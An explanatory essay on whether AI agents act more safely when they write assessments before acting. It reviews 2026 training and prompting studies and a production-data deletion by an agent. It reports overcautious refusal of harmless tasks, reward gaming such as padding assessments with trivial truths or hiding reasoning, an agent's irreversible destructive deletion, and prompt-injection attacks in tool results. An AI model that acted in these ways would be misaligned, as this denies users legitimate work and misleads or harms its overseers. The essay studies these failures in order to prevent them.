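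Adding an instruction to tell the user about such facts recovered much of the lost performance. GPT-4o's success across the retail and airline tasks rose from 52.3% to 57.6%, compared with 57.8% without forced thinking. This is a reason to show an assessment to the user instead of keeping it in a private log. But showing it won't fix the problem if the assessment misses what matters. Working the private thoughts from failed runs into the agent's replies corrected the first wrong change to the shop's records in 6.5% of cases, about the same as padding the replies with extra words (6.1%). Adding the facts that the agent had told the customer in a successful run corrected it in 11.7%.

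Agents can also reason about something when they should check it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that did a calculation in their reasoning when they should have run code, or worded a search query to favor an answer they already expected. One agent reasoned that it couldn't access an online document and gave up without trying to open it.

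The effect of thinking first also depends on the task. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), it helped Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Opus with perception and planning in simulated physical tasks, but they became significantly worse at precise movements. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that thinking does little to improve a model's decisions on whether to refuse a harmful request, because the first few lines of reasoning largely determine the decision.

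### Keeping track of locked files

When writing helps, the model may be working something out as it writes, or it may be using the text as a note to consult later. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated these two explanations with a small file-management task.

The agent has three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and shows which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent therefore has to work out each lock's current state from its starting state and the flips since then. For example, a file that started unlocked and was flipped twice is unlocked again. The agent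 can also query a file's lock, which uses one of its eight turns.

Mouseli and Moayedi ran this mainly with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open-weight models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt, but they always kept the commands and their results, so the agent always had the evidence it needed. The table shows the share of attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked file.

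| What the agent wrote and kept | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Fresh reasoning each turn, only past commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Fresh reasoning, past replies kept without their reasoning | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Fresh reasoning, all past reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Almost all the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of action. For Qwen3-8B in short episodes, fresh reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping the old reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Fresh reasoning also lowered the rate in every other Qwen3 model tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

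Qwen3-8B completed the whole task without a violation in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so reasoning didn't help by making the agent reluctant to act. More checking doesn't explain the improvement either, because the agent queried locks about three times per episode without reasoning, roughly twice as often as with it. Of the 112 times that Qwen3-8B without reasoning targeted a locked log file, 106 involved a file whose most recent explicit status in the prompt was "locked", with no change since. In those cases the agent had the relevant fact but didn't apply it to the command, whereas agents in the reservation tasks described earlier usually went wrong because they hadn't opened the second record.

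Keeping old reasoning helped more in longer episodes, lowering the violation rate by 2.8 points in those with sixteen turns and seven lock changes. Results from larger agents are mixed. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted all past reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash as it worked through 80 long tasks, and its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. Most of that gain came from the security and web tasks, and its coding score hardly changed. But according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning consistently helped MiniMax's model on agent benchmarks, especially in long searches and software work.

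In a second experiment, Wang, Luo and colleagues stopped the agent partway through a task and changed what it could see. Deleting all of its reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.675, but keeping just the latest reasoning left the score at 0.872. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, deleting its reasoning made no difference. Old reasoning seems to matter while it is the only record of a conclusion. An agent on a long job could therefore keep its findings in a file and write a fresh assessment from them before each consequential action.

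### Old notes after a change

An agent's note can be correct when written but become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 saved moments at which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that the file had just been locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it could see its old notes, and in 10 when it couldn't. But notes helped when they were still true. In another 75 cases, where the notes correctly recorded a file as locked and nothing had changed, keeping them cut attempts to move the file from 19 to 3.

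Fresh reasoning made the agent more responsive to the announcement. On a scale where 0 means the announcement had no net effect on the action and 1 means the action always followed it, Qwen3-8B with its notes scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning and 0.33 with it. Even with fresh reasoning, the agent was still far from reliable, and it tried to move the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases.

In all 21, the same file's lock had also flipped earlier in the episode, and the agent seems to have confused the new announcement with the old one. Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", and told the agent that each one was a separate event. In a new comparison, the labels cut these errors from 26 to 13. The labels did little for Qwen3.5-9B, which often queried the file instead of moving it.

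This affects when an agent should write its assessment. If the April agent had listed its facts at the start of the task, the list would have covered the staging environment and its credentials, but not the token or the delete command, which came up only later. An old assessment may also give false comfort, since the agent can read "unlocked" in its own words and proceed without checking what has happened since.

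### A correct list of facts was not enough

Mouseli and Moayedi next took 400 saved decisions for each model and changed the text just before the command. In one version, they inserted a correct table of every file's lock and location, which they had generated from the history. In another, they inserted a row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning, and in a third, they inserted reasoning the model had written in a different episode.

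| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B: attempts on locked files | Qwen3.5-9B: attempts on locked files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Dots | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| Correct table of the current state | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The table of facts made each attempt safer, but it also led the agents to make many more attempts. With the table, Qwen3-8B issued 148 move commands, up from 79 without it, and queried a lock 18 times, down from 155. In total, it tried to move more locked files with the table, often ones that the table listed as locked. The results with dots show that extra length alone didn't help.

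The agents' earlier notes also seemed to help them avoid locked files. Mouseli and Moayedi sorted the sentences in those notes by whether they mentioned a lock, an action or both, then had the agents choose commands without fresh reasoning. With no notes, Qwen3.5-9B chose a command that targeted a locked file in 39 of 400 decisions. That fell to 24 when it saw only the sentences that mentioned a lock but no action, and to 8 when it saw only those that mentioned both, along the lines of "beta.log is locked, so I should leave it alone". Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

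An assessment that only lists facts resembles the table in this experiment, except that an agent writing its own list has to work out each entry, while these agents were given theirs. Still, a correct list may make an agent more ready to act without making it better at choosing the action.

### The action followed the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether the agent's reasoning or the history decides the action when the two disagree. They made two copies of each saved history that differed only in whether a particular log file was locked at the start. They let the model reason about each copy and then swapped the reasoning between the two copies.

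Qwen3-8B, using its own reasoning, moved the file in none of the 114 histories where the file was locked and in 45 of the 114 where it was unlocked. When given the locked histories with the reasoning written for the unlocked ones, it tried to move the locked file in 43 of the 114, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

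The same thing happened with Qwen3-8B when the lock had flipped once and the agent had to infer its current state. It tried to move the locked file in 4 of 122 cases with its own reasoning and in 39 with the swapped reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B seldom tried to move the file with either reasoning, so the swap changed little.

The conclusion of the reasoning seems to affect the agent's decision more than its statements of fact. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the explicit statements about the lock, swapping "locked" and "unlocked", the agent's decision about whether to move the file changed in only one pair. One edited text read "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone.

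In this task, the text written before the action influenced the action, which is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to write assessments. It also means that a mistake in the text can carry over into the action. An agent that writes "this volume belongs to staging" may then delete the volume, even if a log earlier in its context shows otherwise.

### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

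An agent can fail to take in a new observation even when nothing else competes for its attention. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) call this belief inertia. In their example, an agent arrives at a table, receives a description that includes a knife, and then writes that it still needs to find a knife.

They collected 100 such cases from agents they had trained to play ALFWorld. To estimate what an agent believed, they stopped it, asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared how strongly the model leaned towards each answer. They then subtracted the model's leaning when asked the same question without any history. Before the agent's last action, its belief was close to neutral. After the action but before the result, it had formed a strong and wrong expectation, which the result weakened only slightly. Long histories were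 not the cause, since 95% of the cases persisted when the agent could see only its two most recent turns.

Wang, Leong and colleagues then tried several ways of making the agent write about its situation before it reasoned and acted. In the simplest, the agent stated its current belief, for example "The fridge is currently closed. I am holding the apple." In others, it repeated the latest observation first, reflected on its progress towards the goal, or predicted the result of a possible action. In their own method, Estimate-Verify-Update, the agent writes what it expected its last action to do, compares that with what it observed, and then revises its description of the situation.

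Most of these methods beat writing no description at all, and Estimate-Verify-Update did best. The team published that comparison only as a chart, but it gave figures for its own method. The method raised DeepSeek V3.2's success in unfamiliar ALFWorld households from 42.3% to 47.6% when the model otherwise acted without reasoning. When the model already reasoned before every action, success rose less, from 47.6% to 49.8%, or about three more of the 134 games. Reasoning also went with a smaller gain in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, where success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 46.0% to 52.2% without other reasoning and from 57.8% to 60.9% with it. Small models that the team trained to use the method gained more.

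More writing alone doesn't explain the result. An agent prompted to reflect several times used more reasoning tokens than one using Estimate-Verify-Update (153 against 138) but succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%). Wang, Leong and colleagues argue that stating an expectation gives the agent something definite to check against. However, the model writes its "expectation" with the new observation already in its prompt, so it could adjust the expectation to fit. Having the agent write its expectation before making the call would be a stricter test.

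The team also gave the agent a correct description of the current state, much like Mouseli and Moayedi's table, and this time it clearly raised success. The most likely reason for the difference is that these agents still reasoned between reading the description and acting, while the agents with the table had to issue a command immediately.

### What to write just before the act

These results favor having the agent write a new assessment after its lookups, just before it acts. The assessment should list the observations the agent relies on, in the order it made them, and what has changed since each one. It should also include any lookup result that differed from what the agent expected.

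The assessment should also end with a conclusion, which the sample for the April deletion lacks. It could say, "Production may use this volume and I can't undo a deletion, so I will not delete it until I have confirmed on the host which services use it." Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments suggest that such a sentence influences the next command more than the rows above it do.

The evidence for this advice is still limited. The clearest comes from two models with fewer than ten billion parameters, working with four files. In that task, an attempt to move a locked file fails, so the agents never faced an action they couldn't undo. They also wrote free-form reasoning, which ran to about 8,300 characters per turn at Qwen3-8B's usual length. A short template might not leave room for the reasoning that helped.

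Tests on larger models don't settle whether written assessments help. Forcing GPT-5 and its contemporaries to use a think tool often hurt their performance, but they had to use it before every step, including harmless ones. As described earlier, more reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b open the second record and act more selectively, but nobody asked it to write an assessment. No one seems to have published a comparable test on the frontier models of late 2026. Those models can already reason before they act, so a useful test would leave reasoning on for every agent, require a written assessment from only half of them, and count how many harmful actions each group takes and how many legitimate ones it completes.

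## How can agents be trained to write accurate assessments?

Prompting an agent to fill in a template can't make the entries true, but training might. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that earned more reward. This requires a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. For a finished task this is often easy, because the reward can depend on whether the tests pass. A sentence such as "only staging uses this volume" is harder to reward, because computing the reward requires knowing which services use the volume.

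Three methods get their training reward from different sources. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to compare an agent's claims with the true state of a simulated world. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent forecast the result of its next command, then checks the forecast by running the command. MOSAIC, the method in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), has a language model read two complete runs of the same task and choose the better one.

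| Method | What the agent writes before it acts | What supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | A list of claims, each with a degree of certainty | A judge model that sees the true state of the game, plus success in the game |
| ANTE | A one-sentence summary, a forecast, and a decision to trust the forecast or not | The result of the command, plus hidden tests at the end |
| MOSAIC | A plan and an optional safety check | A judge model that compares pairs of whole runs |

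### Claims checked against a simulated world

Agent-BRACE divides the agent into two models. The belief model receives the goal, its previous list of claims and the newest observation, and writes an updated list. The action model receives the goal, the new list and the newest observation, and chooses an action. It doesn't receive the rest of the history, so the list has to contain everything it needs from earlier steps. Singh and colleagues built both from the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B in one experiment and Qwen3-4B in another.

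Each claim carries one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The instructions tie these labels to evidence. "Confirmed" is for something the agent observed on this turn, "almost certain" for something it saw earlier and has had no reason to doubt, and "possible" for a guess about a place it hasn't visited. The list of claims must cover the agent's location, the known exits, the objects that matter to the goal, what the agent is carrying, and its progress, and must not contain plans or recommendations.

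The experiments used TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. The models trained only on Quest, in which the agent finds keys, opens containers and collects a target object. The tests used harder Quest games and two other kinds of game, Treasure (finding an object in a maze) and Cooking (finding a recipe, gathering the ingredients and preparing the meal). Before reinforcement learning, the belief model learned to imitate lists written by GPT-5.4 mini, which mainly taught it the format.

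The belief model's reward for each list was

R = F × (T + C + D + S) ÷ 4

| Term | How it works | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Format, F | Zero if the list breaks the required structure | Malformed lists that still earn reward |
| Tracking, T | Share of new facts the list includes, times the share of its claims that the new observation has not made out of date | Ignoring new facts or keeping old claims after an observation contradicts them |
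| Correctness, C | Share of checked claims that are right, with half credit for a true claim that has the wrong label | Invented claims |
| Diversity, D | Highest when the claims are spread evenly over the seven labels | Giving every claim the same label |
| Success, S | A reward for winning the game, discounted at each step | Lists that don't help the action model |

Suppose a new room description contains four new facts. The model adds three of them, and one of the ten claims on its list now contradicts the description. The tracking term is 3/4 × 9/10 = 0.675.

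Without the diversity term, the correctness term might reward agents for overstating their confidence. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a door leads to the kitchen, and the judge gives a true claim full credit if it is labelled "confirmed" and half credit if it is labelled "possible". Writing "confirmed" earns 0.6 on average, while writing "possible" earns 0.3. The diversity term counteracts this by rewarding the use of weaker labels, but it rewards them whether or not the evidence is weak. An agent that had seen every room in a small house could earn more diversity reward by labelling some of its confirmed facts "probable".

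### Success in the games

The agents that wrote graded claims won more games on average than those that acted directly or reasoned freely. The first two results columns below show average success across the three kinds of game.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Qwen3-4B, average | Qwen3-4B, Cooking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 65.3% | 69.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, acting directly | 58.3% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
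| Reinforcement learning, free reasoning before each action | 45.3% | 54.2% | 13.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% | 69.0% |

Agents trained to reason freely did worse on average than agents trained to act directly. With the 3-billion-parameter model, they did worse in all three games. With the 4-billion-parameter model, they did worse only in Cooking and slightly better in Quest and Treasure. Cooking was also the only game in which Agent-BRACE did worse than direct action with the larger model.

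The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing claims, since Agent-BRACE also had a second model, a judge, and examples from GPT-5.4 mini. When Singh and colleagues removed those examples and the game-specific instructions, average success with Qwen3-4B fell to 69.3%, below the 74.0% of the agent that acted directly.

The degrees of certainty seem useful. When the belief model could write only "confirmed" or "unknown", average success fell from 79.3% to 65.3% with Qwen3-4B and from 72.8% to 68.3% with Qwen2.5-3B. Training the belief model mattered more, since the averages fell to 56.7% and 51.3% when Singh and colleagues froze it and trained only the action model. A model that can describe a situation in the right format may still need training before its descriptions lead to better actions.

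This could also explain why a plain list of facts worked here but not in the file-management task described earlier, where a correct table of locks led agents to attempt more moves on locked files. Those agents had never practised acting from such a table, whereas the action model in Agent-BRACE spent nearly all its training acting from such a list.

### Were the claims true?

Winning more games doesn't prove that the lists were accurate. In one variant with Qwen3-4B, Singh and colleagues removed the tracking and correctness terms, so the reward no longer depended on whether a claim was true. Average success fell by only 4 points, to 75.3%, and in Cooking it rose from 69.0% to 82.0%. The action model can apparently learn to use lists that aren't checked for accuracy.

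The Brier score is a more direct measure. It is the average squared difference between the probability stated for each claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A claim made with 75% confidence scores 0.06 if true and 0.56 if false. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

To calculate the score, Singh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities, such as 1 for "confirmed" and 0.5 for "possible", and treated the judge model's verdicts as the truth. With Qwen3-4B in Quest, the score fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14 (lower is better). That is still worse than the 0.25 from always answering "possible", although they describe the result as better than chance.

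Much of the problem comes from scoring "unknown" as a probability of 0, as if the agent had called the claim false. Yet claims with that label were true 68% of the time early on and 54% later. A claim labelled "unknown" that turns out to be true gets the worst possible score of 1, although the agent has said only that it doesn't know. The share of claims labelled "confirmed" also grew from 21% to 52% over a game, which would lower the Brier score even if the agent became no better at judging its uncertainty.

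The results for individual labels are more encouraging. Claims labelled "confirmed" were true at least 95% of the time, and those labelled "almost certain" at least 91%. The model usually erred by being too cautious, which is better than being overconfident when an agent is about to delete something. Claims it labelled "possible" were true far more than half the time.

### How an agent could game the judge

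Ge and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that a judge model only approximates correctness and that agents can learn to exploit rewards based on one. An agent could easily exploit Agent-BRACE's formula even if the judge never made a mistake. The formula measures correctness as the share of checked claims that are true, so an agent can raise its score by adding obviously true claims. An agent with three claims, one of them false, scores 0.67. If it adds seven trivial truths about the room it is in, it scores 0.90. The added claims also reduce the penalty for leaving an outdated claim on the list.

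In the PocketOS case, an assessment with 19 accurate statements about the staging environment and one false statement about what the token could delete would have scored 0.95 for correctness. To avoid this, the reward would have to weight each claim by how much harm would follow if it were false, and somebody would have to set the weights. The format rules limit to some extent how much a model can pad an assessment with accurate but less important statements. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a model would learn to do this.

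The correctness term also rewards lucky guesses, because it compares a claim with the world rather than with the agent's evidence. An agent that wrote "confirmed: production does not use this volume" without looking would receive full credit if the claim happened to be true. Under the look-or-ask standard described earlier, that claim would still count as open. A reward for well-founded claims would need to check that the observation cited beside each claim exists and supports it. A judge model could do that from the transcript, without knowing the true state of the world.

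Developers can check an agent's assessments against the truth in TextWorld, which generates its games and so has a complete record of every room, lock and object. No such record exists for a company's live systems. If PocketOS had kept a complete and current list of what depended on each volume, the agent could have read it. To train agents on realistic work, developers would have to build copies of such systems in which they decide what depends on what, and then hope that the habit of accurate assessment carries over to live systems. Agent-BRACE gives only modest evidence that it would. The Qwen3-4B version's skill transferred from Quest to Treasure, but in ALFWorld, the household simulation, it succeeded in 30.7% of tasks, compared with 27.9% for direct action.

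### Forecasts checked by running the command

ANTE avoids the need for a complete record by having the agent predict something that will soon be visible. Before every tool call, the agent writes a short block with three parts. The first is a one-sentence summary of what the agent has established and what is still broken. The second is a forecast of whether the command it is about to run will finish without an error and, if the command runs a test, whether the test will pass. The third is "trust" if the agent stands by the forecast or "abstain" if it doesn't. The agent runs the command in either case.

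A program with no language model in it compares the output with the forecast. Many steps offer little to compare. When the agent edits a file, for example, the program can check only whether the edit command ran without an error. In the repository tasks used for the first stage of training, about 13% of steps ran a test whose result the program could read, and the trust decision earned or lost reward only on those steps.

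In that first stage, the model imitated 12,500 successful runs by a stronger agent. Ge and colleagues wanted the forecasts in these examples to be right, so their program filled in what had actually happened, replacing the stronger agent's own forecast of a test result 59,212 times. But the corrected forecasts contain information that nobody had when the agent acted, so a model that imitates them learns to state outcomes it can't know. Ideal assessments written by people who already knew how each accident ended would have the same flaw. Ge and colleagues rely on the second stage, reinforcement learning, to correct this in their model, because in that stage the model makes its own forecasts and then sees the results.

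During the second stage, the training adjusts the forecast directly towards the observed result. A separate reward teaches the agent when to trust it.

### When it pays to trust a forecast

The trust reward works like a bet. Let q be the probability that the forecast is right. The agent gains α if it trusts a correct forecast and loses γ if it trusts a wrong one. (A correct forecast that the command will crash earns nothing.) On average, trusting therefore earns

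q·α − (1 − q)·γ

which is positive when q is greater than γ ÷ (α + γ). If the developers want trust to pay only above some target accuracy q*, they set that fraction equal to q* and solve for the penalty:

γ = α·q* ÷ (1 − q*)

Suppose α is 1 and the target is 80%. The penalty is then 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and trusting a forecast that has probability q of being right earns 5q − 4 on average. This is 0.5 when q is 90%, 0 when q is 80% and −1 when q is 60%.

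If abstaining cost nothing, the agent would abstain whenever q was below 80%. ANTE charges a small fee κ for it. With a fee of 0.5, trusting is better than abstaining when 5q − 4 is greater than −0.5, which means when q is above 70%. Between 70% and 80%, trusting loses reward on average but loses less than abstaining would. In general, the switch point is

q* − κ ÷ (α + γ)

The fee is there because the examples from the first stage had the agent abstain before every test, and the agent has to unlearn that.

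Ge and colleagues used far more permissive settings. With α at 0.05, γ at 0.0625 and κ at 0.02, the target is about 56% and the switch point is about 38%. An agent that follows this reward will endorse forecasts that it thinks are more likely wrong than right. That does little harm in a disposable container, where a failed test wastes a few seconds.

The same formula gives a much stricter threshold for a permanent deletion. With the earlier values of 1 for a correct deletion and −50 for a wrong one, the agent should delete only if it is more than 98.0% sure (50 ÷ 51). If a wrong deletion scores −100, the threshold rises to 99.0%. A developer could train with penalties this large, but the agent would need a great many examples to learn the difference between 98% and 99%.

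Ge and colleagues also had to stop the agent from earning reward with easy forecasts. The agent can forecast that a test command will give "pass", "fail" or no result. It can guarantee "no result" by writing the command in a form the checking program can't read, so the researchers gave no trust reward for correctly forecasting that outcome. An agent could also fill its run with tests whose results were obvious, but the length of runs and the share of steps with a scored forecast held steady during training.

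### What the forecasts added

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs. An agent resolves a bug if its fix makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. Ge and colleagues trained matched agents on versions of the same example runs that differed in what the agent wrote before each call.

| What the agent wrote, and how it trained | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
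| Reasoning only | 24.4% | 41.8% | 51.0% |
| Reasoning and a summary | 25.2% | 43.4% | 52.4% |
| Summary, forecast and decision, with no reward for the decision | 25.4% | 43.6% | 54.2% |
| Full ANTE | 27.2% | 46.2% | 57.2% |

The full method resolved 57.2% of the bugs with the largest model, 6.2 points more than the matched agent that only reasoned. The summary alone added 1.4 points, forecasts added another 1.8, and the trust reward and a method of assigning credit to individual steps together added the last 3.0. The credit method compares steps that have the same forecast across different runs of the same task, so a good step in a failed run can still earn credit.

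Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The margins of error come from testing a single trained model repeatedly, so they don't include variation between training runs. But the ranking was the same at all three sizes, and ANTE also led on three sets of command-line tasks.

During training, the 32-billion-parameter model's forecasts of test results improved from 44% correct to 69%. The agent learned to abstain from forecasting mainly on the steps that remained uncertain. Ge and colleagues then had the working agent draft three alternative actions whenever it abstained or predicted a failed test, and run the one with the best forecast. This raised the share of bugs resolved by 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, and used 31% more tokens with the smallest model.

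### The summary that nobody checks

The summary is the part of ANTE's block closest to a situation assessment. It is also the only part that reinforcement learning doesn't train directly, "since nothing checks a summary", as Ge and colleagues put it. The agent learns to write summaries by imitation in the first stage. After that, its summaries may drift as the rest of the network changes, without any feedback on whether they are accurate.

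Checking a forecast can still expose a false summary. In one run, the agent was fixing a function in Django, a web framework, that is supposed to reject web addresses containing line breaks. It wrote in its summary that the function already rejected them and forecast that its test script would pass, though it abstained from trusting that forecast. The script failed. In its next summary, the agent wrote that the function accepted such addresses and correctly explained why, then fixed the bug. It had confidently misstated the function's current behavior, and found the mistake only because a prediction depended on it.

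However, the forecast must be about the right consequence. In the April accident, the delete command ran without an error. An agent that forecast "this command will finish cleanly" would have been correct and earned its reward, even though the command deleted production data. A useful forecast would have been "the production site will still be able to read its data after this call". In a training environment, a program could check that after every risky command. Outside training, the check comes too late to prevent irreversible damage, so the agent must already have learned to forecast well in environments where mistakes do little harm.

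### Comparing whole runs

In MOSAIC, the agent writes a plan at each step and may then write a safety check covering possible harm, whether the action can be undone, changes in permissions, and anything suspicious in recent tool results. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task with an explanation. MOSAIC doesn't grade individual statements.

For each training task, the agent makes four attempts. GPT-4o compares them in pairs, including their plans and safety checks, and judges which is safer and more appropriate. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, for a total of 0 to 3. It can earn up to 2 more points for correct formatting and loses points for turns longer than 400 tokens.

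A judge that grades attempts one at a time may label all four "appropriate". The model then learns nothing from that task, because this kind of training depends on differences within the group. A judge that compares the attempts can still favour the one that looked something up over the one that guessed. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that graded attempts separately, the model refused 79% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% in the main run, and planted instructions in tool results misled it more often (44% against 33%).

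The judge also had faults, which the agent can learn. In one training run, it preferred whichever attempt it read first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomized the order, which removes the advantage on average but leaves noise in the reward. In one example they published, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge gave the highest score, 2.5, to an attempt that opened a research file and summarized it. It gave the next highest, 2, to an attempt that refused this harmless request, ahead of two that answered from general knowledge, although its instructions were to prefer helping in borderline cases.

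Rewarding a run partly for how its reasoning reads carries another danger, that the model learns to hide its reasons instead of improving them.

### What the prompt did and what training did

The MOSAIC results come from two experiments. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't train GPT-4o or GPT-5, so for these they compared a plain agent with one that had the MOSAIC prompt and the refusal tool. For the four open-weight models, they compared each model before and after training. The table's harmful and harmless tasks come from AgentHarm, which pairs each malicious request with a similar innocent one. The attacks come from another benchmark, which plants a malicious instruction in the user's message.

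| Model | What changed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens per turn, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt and refusal tool | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 76% → 21% | – |
| GPT-5 | Prompt and refusal tool | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 42% → 26% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Training | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 124 → 182 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Training | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 1,172 → 262 |
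| Phi-4 | Training | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 230 → 175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Training | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | – |

The prompt and the tool changed refusal rates by far the most, without any training. But they also led both GPT models to refuse about one in five harmless tasks, when before they had refused none. The checks worked only where the model recognized a danger. Among the few harmful tasks that GPT-4o still accepted, the average harm score rose from 0.31 to 0.67, probably because the model had thought these tasks were harmless. An agent that mistakes a destructive command for a harmless one, as in the July accident with Prisma, would presumably write a reassuring check.

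Training had smaller and less consistent effects. It made Qwen2.5-7B safer, but when Agarwal and colleagues repeated the training six times, the model refused anywhere from 75% to 94% of harmful tasks and from 8% to 31% of harmless ones. Phi-4 had been refusing too often, and training made it more useful but also easier to attack. The other models each had a single training run, so differences of a few points mean little.

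The clearest evidence for a written check comes from a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with the refusal tool but without a separate place for the safety check. It refused only 59% of harmful tasks, well outside the range of the six repeated runs. It also refused fewer harmless tasks (7%, against 15% with the check), so the check partly just makes the agent more likely to refuse. But the gap between the two refusal rates was wider with the check (72 points against 52), which suggests that the check also helped the agent distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones.

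Training can also make an optional assessment disappear. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a safety check on 72% of turns in AgentHarm and Phi-4 on 30.5%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote one on only 0.1%, so an overseer relying on the checks would have had almost none to read. Before training, it had averaged 88 tokens of safety checks per turn on harmful tasks. The reward gave no points for writing the check, and the length penalty took points away for the added tokens. A turn of 1,172 tokens, the model's average on harmless tasks before training, would lose 1.93 points, while winning every comparison added only 3. Agarwal and colleagues say that the model kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary thinking. They didn't train a version without the penalty to test whether the penalty caused the drop. The model did well by other measures, and its completion of harmless tasks on the attack benchmark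 rose from 44% to 85%.

### Rewarding claims about the present and lists of unknowns

Forecasts are easy to reward because later events soon show whether they were right, and the agent can't raise its score by being persuasive. Claims about the present aren't settled this way, but the agent could restate them as forecasts of what a lookup will return. Instead of writing "only staging uses this volume", it could write "if I ask the host which services use this volume, it will list only staging". A program could run the query before allowing the delete command, reward the agent if the forecast was right, and apply the trust-or-abstain bet to the forecast. This would also give the agent practice at running the query.

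A correct forecast of a lookup's result can still mislead if the lookup is faulty. The reservation search described earlier sometimes returned one match when a second existed. In those cases, an agent that predicted "the search will return one reservation" would be right, and would be rewarded for a misleading answer. Training could even make the problem worse by teaching the agent to rely on such a tool. Developers would need to fix the tools first, or check the forecasts against a record that the agent can't see.

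Training agents to report unknowns is even harder, because an unknown is a question and can't be true or false. Agent-BRACE had this problem when it had to assign a probability to "unknown". ANTE lets an agent express doubt about a forecast, but only for a command it has already decided to run. In the April accident, the agent never raised the question of whether production used the volume, and neither method would have directly penalized that omission. People who knew which facts matter in a text adventure supplied the list of topics that Agent-BRACE must cover. MOSAIC's judge could in principle prefer a run in which the agent raised the right question, but the judge would have to identify that question on its own.

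Trainers can reward an agent for finding the unknown that matters only if they know what it is, which they can ensure by building tasks around one. In some copies of a task, production would share the volume with staging, and in others it wouldn't. The agent would earn reward for checking whether the volume is shared, and then for stopping if it is or going ahead with the deletion if it isn't. The copies in which it isn't shared are essential, because without them an agent could earn full reward by refusing every deletion. Some agents in the reservation tasks became too cautious in a similar way when warned about duplicates.

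The reward should also discourage long lists of irrelevant questions, for example by giving credit only for unknowns that pass CONTRA's test of whether the answer would change what the agent does. Agents trained this way might still learn to spot only the traps their trainers thought of, so the test tasks should contain kinds of hidden dependencies that never appeared in training.

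## Does the agent act on what it has written?

An assessment can be correct and still not affect what the agent does. An agent could write that a volume is shared with production and then delete it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured it in a gambling task where models chose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. The models first calculated a score for each option that favored those they had rarely tried. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) cites the finding that the models' reasoning was correct for 87% of decisions, yet they still chose the best option they had already tried over the one they had just worked out to be best.

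### A written diagnosis before every order

Deb and Krishnan's benchmark comes close to testing compulsory assessments on recent models. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, change over time, and the agent sees only noisy signs of them. The agent must write a rationale to place each weekly order. A grader model reads only the rationale and marks which conditions the agent named as current problems.

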